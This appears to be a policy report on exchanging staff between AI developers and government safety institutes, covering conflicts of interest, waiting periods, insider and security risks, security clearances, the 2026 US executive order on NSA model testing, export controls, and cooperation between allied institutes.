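A government evaluator who returns from a year at A presents the opposite problem. She has no shares in A, but she may have friends there or an informal promise of a job. If her institute bars her from A's models for a year, it loses only 20 days of her work by the same count, but those are the days when her new knowledge would be most useful.

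### Waiting periods after public service

Section 207 of title 18, which Open Casebook's *Regulation of the Conduct of Public Officials* lists as the post-employment statute, restricts former federal officials. They may never contact the government on someone else's behalf about a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. For two years, they also may not do so about specific matters they were responsible for in their last year. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any subject for a year, but staff on the general federal pay scale normally earn too little for this limit to apply.

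These limits mostly concern contact with the government. A CAISI evaluator could join a developer immediately after leaving and help it prepare for CAISI's next test, as long as somebody else spoke to CAISI. She could not reveal trade secrets or classified information, but she could use her general sense of what the testers look for and tend to miss.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules, which apply for up to two years after an official leaves government, can delay her start in a new job. Someone below the senior grades needs permission if, for example, she had official dealings with the new employer or saw sensitive information about its competitors. An AISI evaluator who wanted to join a leading developer would very probably need it. Her department could approve the move, forbid her to lobby the government, limit her new work, or make her wait before starting.

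The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on the most senior cases until October 2025, when the government abolished it. Critics had long called the committee toothless. The Civil Service Commission took over its work on senior officials and special advisers, and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over its work on former ministers. Departments still decide cases involving more junior staff, so AISI's parent department would decide most cases involving AISI evaluators.

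The rules suit people who leave government for good. An engineer on secondment from a developer already has a job to return to, and a six-month wait would keep her out of it. Britain normally lets returning secondees skip the application if their secondment agreement has dealt with the risks, and Congress has lifted the limits in section 207 for the defence department's exchange. A narrower delay could still work. The agreement could let her return to the company at once but bar her for six or 12 months from helping it prepare for the institute's tests. Much of what she knew about particular tests would be out of date by then. The institute would have to trust the company to enforce this.

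### Do prospective jobs change official decisions?

Most research on how the hope of a later job influences officials has looked at those who left government for good. Patent examiners are useful to study because they decide many similar applications, and researchers can find out who later hired them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

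That result alone might only mean that examiners joined firms whose applications they admired. But examiners showed much of the same leniency to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were actively hiring. The US patent office also issued lower-quality patents as a result, judging by how often later patents cited them. Tabakovic and Wollmann consider these findings suggestive of regulatory capture.

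These findings expose a weakness in recusal. Section 208 starts to apply when an official negotiates for a job, but examiners seem to have favoured firms that never hired them, and in many cases they had probably never discussed a job there. A recusal list cannot include every company an evaluator might one day like to work for, because for an AI evaluator that would mean every leading developer.

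Research on bank supervisors suggests the opposite. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the published CVs of American banking regulators to track their moves between government and the private sector. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should have left for industry when enforcement was weak. The finding fits what Lucca and colleagues call regulatory schooling, in which banks hire people for their knowledge of complicated rules, so supervisors gain little from being lenient. But the study compares worker flows with enforcement across states, so it can't show how any one supervisor treated a future employer.

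*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On average, enforcement was tougher when the lawyers later joined private law firms, apparently because a strong record in court made them attractive recruits. But there was some evidence of leniency among smaller groups of lawyers.

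How a prospective job affects an evaluator probably depends on what the new employer wants and what it can see. A developer hiring someone to attack its models wants a person who finds faults, so a serious, well-publicised discovery may be an evaluator's best way to get hired. But an evaluator could be lenient, as the patent examiners seem to have been, in decisions that nobody else notices, such as whether to spend another week on a safeguard that has held so far. An institute could guard against this by having a second person approve every decision to stop testing.

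Some evidence also suggests that waiting periods affect behaviour. The one-year American ban on lobbying one's old agency applies to most officials only if they earn above a certain salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao examined federal payroll records and found an unusual number of salaries just below that level. In the agencies with the most power over well-paid industries, they estimated that about a third of the regulators concerned gave up roughly 5 per cent of their potential pay to avoid the ban. If an institute imposed a waiting period on its senior evaluators, some of its best people might therefore refuse promotion or never join.

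### Matt Clifford and ARIA

A British case from 2026, though not a secondment, shows the problem with rules that are too loose. Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and helped to set up the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Clifford's new job was to lead Anthropic's dealings with governments outside North America. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said that Clifford would recuse himself from any matters involving the company, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and programme spending. Figueiredo (2026) reported this defence in *Anthropic insists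 job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* on 2 September, the day the appointment became public.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest". In that letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant to manage through recusal. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. The Business and Trade Committee then asked, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), what criteria officials had used to approve the arrangement and whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies.

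Chris McDonald, the science minister, replied to Onwurah for the government on 18 September (McDonald, 2026). He wrote that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with the ministry's top civil servant in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could be seen to benefit Anthropic, and information he obtained as chair could not be used to the company's advantage. The ministry had therefore known about the conflict for a month and thought recusal sufficient, but the arrangement ended less than a week after the public heard about it.

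McDonald agreed that Clifford would remain as chair until 6 November, under stricter conditions. ARIA had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards, and Clifford had to make sure that his position did not support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnerships during this period. The ban on partnerships is easier to check than a recusal, because nobody has to judge which discussions might help Anthropic, but it could have deprived ARIA of a useful project.

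McDonald said he was confident in the safeguards and asked his officials to consider stronger procedures for handling conflicts. He named the code of conduct officials had followed, but did not explain how they had decided that recusal was enough or answer Onwurah's question about when it would not be. A ministry deciding whether to accept an engineer from a developer would also have to determine when recusal is not enough.

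The Next Web noted that nobody had accused Clifford of doing anything improper. His critics objected to his knowledge and contacts. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now compete against a well-connected lobbyist who was meant to be their champion. Recusal at ARIA would not have resolved this objection, and his resignation did not resolve it either. A waiting period before he joined Anthropic would have addressed it more directly.

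### Collin Burns and the leadership of CAISI

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. This was an ordinary appointment rather than a secondment. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. According to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), the Washington Post reported that Burns started work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday.

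In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna also says that Burns lost the post four days after he started. The accounts may describe the same week, because onboarding often continues after someone's first day.

The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. One source added that some senior White House figures had not heard in advance that Burns had been chosen. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. If the sources are right, the administration acted at least as much out of distrust of Anthropic as out of concern about a conflict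 of interest.

Burns seems to have had a smaller conflict of interest than many people the government was recruiting at the time. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. The Tech Force was signing up managers who would keep their shares and their jobs at companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

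Burns's recent work at Anthropic was still a problem. The federal rule on impartiality would probably have kept him out of many matters involving the company until a year after he left it, unless the department gave him permission. That would have been awkward for the head of a centre that tests Anthropic's models, but a deputy could have taken those decisions for a few months. A ban on anyone who had worked at a developer would harm CAISI much more, because it would rule out nearly everyone who has trained a leading model, including people who had sold their shares and resigned.

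His removal also added to the turnover in the center's leadership. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February 2025 after a year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Fall resigned in July 2026, three months after replacing Burns. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna's letter cited public reports that the White House had forced him out. The department expected to name a new director within weeks, but the center still had no permanent one in November, ABC News reported.

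The White House had also become more involved in running the center. In October, Reuters relayed a report that six months earlier, at about the time of Burns's removal, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage it. A developer considering lending an engineer to CAISI would therefore have to think about its own standing with the president as well as the engineer's shares. Before the engineer moves or gives anything up, the center should tell her in writing which ties would disqualify her, and get the White House to agree to that list.

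## What security risks does an exchange create for each side?

A developer that takes in a government evaluator risks leaks of its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and unreleased plans. A government that takes in a developer's engineer risks exposing the content of its tests and classified information about threats. Clearances, secrecy laws and restricted access reduce these risks, but they usually also limit what the secondee can learn. A secondee's nationality has mattered more since June 2026, because the United States has moved part of its model testing into a classified programme and has twice restricted foreign access to new American models.

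### What a developer could lose

Anyone who copies a model's weights can retrain the model or run it without the developer's safeguards. However, weights are too large to memorise and slow to copy. A model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up two terabytes, which would take almost two days to send over a connection limited to 100 megabits a second. A developer that limits and monitors outgoing traffic therefore has a fair chance of noticing the transfer. A secondee can also test a model through an ordinary interface, without access to the weights.

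The companies' existing defences may be a bigger problem than secondees. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told The Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If Irving is right, giving one more vetted person access adds little to the risk of theft. A foreign intelligence service might still be especially interested in someone with accounts at both a developer and a government institute.

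Training methods are much easier to take. A researcher could describe the result of a year's experiments on one page, or from memory, and a rival who read it could skip the experiments that failed. Plans are just as easy to take, although a release date loses its value once the model is out.

The secondee might accidentally pass these secrets to a rival. An evaluator who returns to AISI from one developer will go on to test the others, and may later work for one of them. Elizabeth Kelly led the American institute when it made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she has since joined Anthropic. She was a permanent official, not a secondee, and nobody has accused her of passing anything on. But OpenAI would have reason to consider such moves before letting a government evaluator sit in on its research meetings.

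### The theft of Google's AI secrets

The best-documented insider case at an AI developer involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors said he pasted it into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Meanwhile he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

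Ding had an ordinary permanent job and used his normal access. He took knowledge that would help someone else build the computers to train a model, but not the weights of a model. Google discovered the main uploads only after he had resigned, more than 18 months after they began. A 12-month secondee who did the same might be back at her home employer before anyone noticed.

No publicly known theft from an AI developer involved a secondee. This is only weak evidence that secondments are low-risk, because there are hardly any known secondees and companies don't always report thefts.

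### What a government could lose

A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon includes questions and a guide to marking the answers. The marking guide may be more dangerous than the questions, since it shows which answers would work. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to refuse only those, and the test would no longer measure how dangerous the model was.

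Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model gives dangerous answers to 80 of them, or 40 per cent. A returning engineer remembers 50 of the questions, 20 of which had drawn dangerous answers, and her company trains the model to refuse all 50. The model now gives 60 dangerous answers, so its score falls to 30 per cent, but it still gives dangerous answers to 40 per cent of the 150 questions that nobody leaked.

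This could happen without any intent to cheat. The engineer might write practice questions that closely resemble the ones she had seen, and her team might use them in training. The institute can protect itself fairly easily by withholding some questions from all secondees. In the example, a score of zero on the 50 familiar questions and 40 per cent on the rest would reveal the problem.

Threat assessments are harder to protect. A warning that a certain group has tried to obtain a certain chemical may reveal that an agency has an informant in the group or is reading its messages. Governments therefore circulate summaries that leave out how they got the information. A developer can use the summary to decide which requests its model should refuse, but its staff can't judge for themselves how reliable the warning is.

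### Secrecy laws and contracts

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information that they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. The act also covers professors on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and company staff on the defence department's talent exchange. The Economic Espionage Act, under which the jury convicted Ding, applies to everyone. It allows up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret and 15 for doing so to benefit a foreign government.

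Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 covers civil servants and people who work for the government under contract. Breaking it carries up to two years in prison, but for most people it applies only to damaging disclosures in certain fields, such as defence, intelligence and international relations. A set of questions about a model's persuasive ability might fall outside all of those fields. The National Security Act 2023 carries up to life in prison for passing protected information to a foreign power, and up to 14 years for trade secrets. Neither act would help much against a secondee who told a rival company about a developer's training methods, so the developer would mainly have to sue under her confidentiality agreement.

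These laws work best against someone who copies files. If someone only remembers a secret, the government or company would have to show a court which secret she misused, probably by describing it in some detail. A confidentiality agreement can make this easier by listing the protected subjects in advance, but a very detailed list would itself be worth stealing.

A debriefing at the end of the secondment can at least reduce honest mistakes. The host collects the researcher's devices, closes her accounts and reviews what she worked on, and they agree in writing which subjects she may discuss. The host should also name a member of its staff she can ask if she is unsure later, so that she doesn't have to guess or say nothing.

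### How long clearance takes

In 2024 and 2025 the US government took about eight months on average to process top secret clearances, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. A developer's engineer who applied on the first day of a 12-month secondment would have about four months left for classified work, or about 16 months if the secondment lasted two years. Agencies can grant interim clearances sooner, but these don't give access to every kind of file.

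In Britain, the vetting agency has aimed to finish developed vetting, which is needed for regular access to top secret material, in about 95 days, but government auditors found in 2023 that it had often missed its targets. Applicants normally need to have lived in the UK for ten years, or five years for the more common security check. That could exclude many of the researchers AISI would want to borrow, since AI developers recruit from all over the world.

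If the checks started before the secondment, the engineer and her company would have to commit most of a year ahead, and the work might look quite different by the time she arrived. It would be better to clear a small pool of people whom the institute could call on at short notice. Something like this may already be under way in the United States. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave officials 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. It also told defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, which may include help with vetting the companies' staff. It is unclear whether anyone has joined the reserve yet, or whether its members would get clearances in advance.

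Clearance also covers less than a developer or an institute might like. Investigators look for debts, crimes, dishonesty and foreign ties that might make someone disloyal to the state, so an engineer who favours her own company can still pass easily.

### Restricting what a secondee sees

The host can limit a secondee to the files and systems that her task requires, and give her a separate laptop that can't connect to her home employer's network. The access limits hinder her work more than the laptop, which barely affects it, but how much more depends on what the host is protecting.

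| What could leak | Who loses | Most useful protection | What the secondee misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Access through an interface, with limits on copying | Little, for most kinds of testing |
| Training methods | Developer | No access to the training teams' files and meetings | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Release plans | Developer | A short list of people who may know | How the company weighs safety against a deadline |
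| Test questions | Government | A reserve of unseen questions | Little |
| Threat assessments | Government | Clearance, or a summary without sources | With a summary, how far to trust a warning |

The developer can therefore protect its weights, and the government can protect its tests, without spoiling the secondment. Withholding training methods and release decisions would do more harm, because they are among the main things a government evaluator would go to a developer to learn about. If the company excludes her from every meeting on those subjects, she will spend the year testing a model through an interface, which she could have done at AISI.

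A developer could compromise by letting a visiting researcher study one finished project in full. She might read the records of a model released a year ago, talk to the people who trained it, and learn which warnings they took seriously. The methods would have lost some of their commercial value by then, but the lessons about judgement would mostly still apply. An institute could likewise let a developer's engineer study a test it no longer uses.

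### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that gave an intelligence agency a central role in American model testing. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber attack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of military networks, decides which models pass the threshold to become "covered frontier models".

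The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government then helps choose those partners. The order rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence for new models.

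The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, including limits on how it uses and discloses what it receives. The order doesn't define "appropriate" or mention secondments. But an engineer working for the government while on leave from a rival developer is a clear example of insider risk, so any serious requirements would have to cover her.

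The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers that take part may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results, and that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a target. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advised companies to consider how joining could affect their intellectual property and competitive position.

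### What the government has built since June

The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check what it requires on insider risk. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported in August that the agency was in extensive talks with leading developers, and that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

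By late September the US government was evidently reviewing new models in some form. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report in which a senior official defended the request that developers withhold models from AISI. The official said that American review came first "with every new frontier model that comes out". The administration also runs a programme called Gold Eagle, under which the government reportedly must approve the organisations that get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

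The order has probably made CAISI less important as a host. It gives NIST's director a consulting role in designing the process, but does not name him among the officials the NSA must consult when deciding whether a model is covered. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and asked that CAISI be allowed to keep working alongside the NSA. An engineer seconded from a developer to CAISI might now find that the most important cyber tests are taking place elsewhere.

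The NSA belongs to both the defence department and the intelligence community, so unlike CAISI it can use their two talent exchanges with companies. The order has therefore moved work from an agency that can't borrow a developer's engineer to one that can. In practice, the engineer would have to be an American citizen with a high clearance, and the defence exchange's limits on commercial information would still prevent her from working with rivals' unreleased models.

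She could still help to build the benchmark, but that might be the most sensitive job. A covered model may face a 30-day wait and government involvement in choosing its first users, so a company that knew the exact threshold could try to train a model to score just below it. The order does allow the government to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a developer can learn a lot from a result without knowing the questions.

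The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The proposal doesn't mention secondments, but the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from such centres. Those staff would know less than a developer's engineer about how the largest models are trained, but they could start sooner and have access to more information.

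### Export controls on models

American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule generally does not apply to permanent residents, but it would apply to most foreign secondees. Explaining a controlled design to a secondee could therefore require a licence.

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models. Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that the rule made an exception for "permanent regular employees" of organisations based in the most trusted countries. A British civil servant seconded to an American developer might have qualified. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

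On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials were reportedly worried that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

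Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees and those of certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. This exemption could easily have excluded a secondee from AISI, even one who worked at Anthropic every day, because her employer would still have been a British ministry and Anthropic described the approved organisations as American. The department lifted the controls at the end of June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that they had lasted less than three weeks and had also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries.

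The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also publicly advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce often sends companies private letters of this kind about sales to particular customers in China, but had never sent one so broad. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

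The directive took effect within a day, even if it was unlawful. A secondee can't spend half her year waiting for a judgment, so her agreement needs to specify what she will do if she suddenly loses access.

### Exchanges between allied institutes

American security clearances are normally open only to citizens. A foreigner with rare skills can get limited access in exceptional cases, and an allied government can vouch for officials it has cleared, as it does for military exchange officers. But American agencies can mark a document as closed to all foreigners, including cleared ones. A British evaluator would need her own clearance and the NSA's agreement for each kind of material.

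Unclassified work has also become harder for foreign researchers. In early 2026, American news outlets reported that NIST planned to limit most foreign researchers to about three years in its laboratories and to restrict when they could enter. A 12-month visit to CAISI would fit within that limit, but foreign visitors would face closer scrutiny.

Access to models also depends on politics. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra the week before. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* could not establish the reason. Butcher later attributed Anthropic's decision to a White House order. The administration restored AISI's access to unreleased models in October, after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied for it.

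Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more of this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, he called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious" because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The reversal in October somewhat weakens his prediction, since it suggests that the administration still sees some value in British testing, or at least in good relations with Britain.

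AISI and CAISI could still exchange staff, but it would be safest to limit them to work that needs neither clearance nor unreleased models. Secondees could improve testing software, study why tests underestimate models' capabilities, or compare results on public models. This would pass on much of the skill that makes an evaluator valuable, but it would do much less for tests of whether models can assist with biological weapons or cyber attacks, where both governments most need help.

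For those subjects, the two governments would have to agree on access as well as staff. After the June controls, a paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommended that countries like Britain negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee for secondees could specify who is covered, which classes of model and what level of classified material they can access, and a fixed period of notice before either side withdraws that access. Even 30 days' notice would let an evaluator finish a test and hand over her work.
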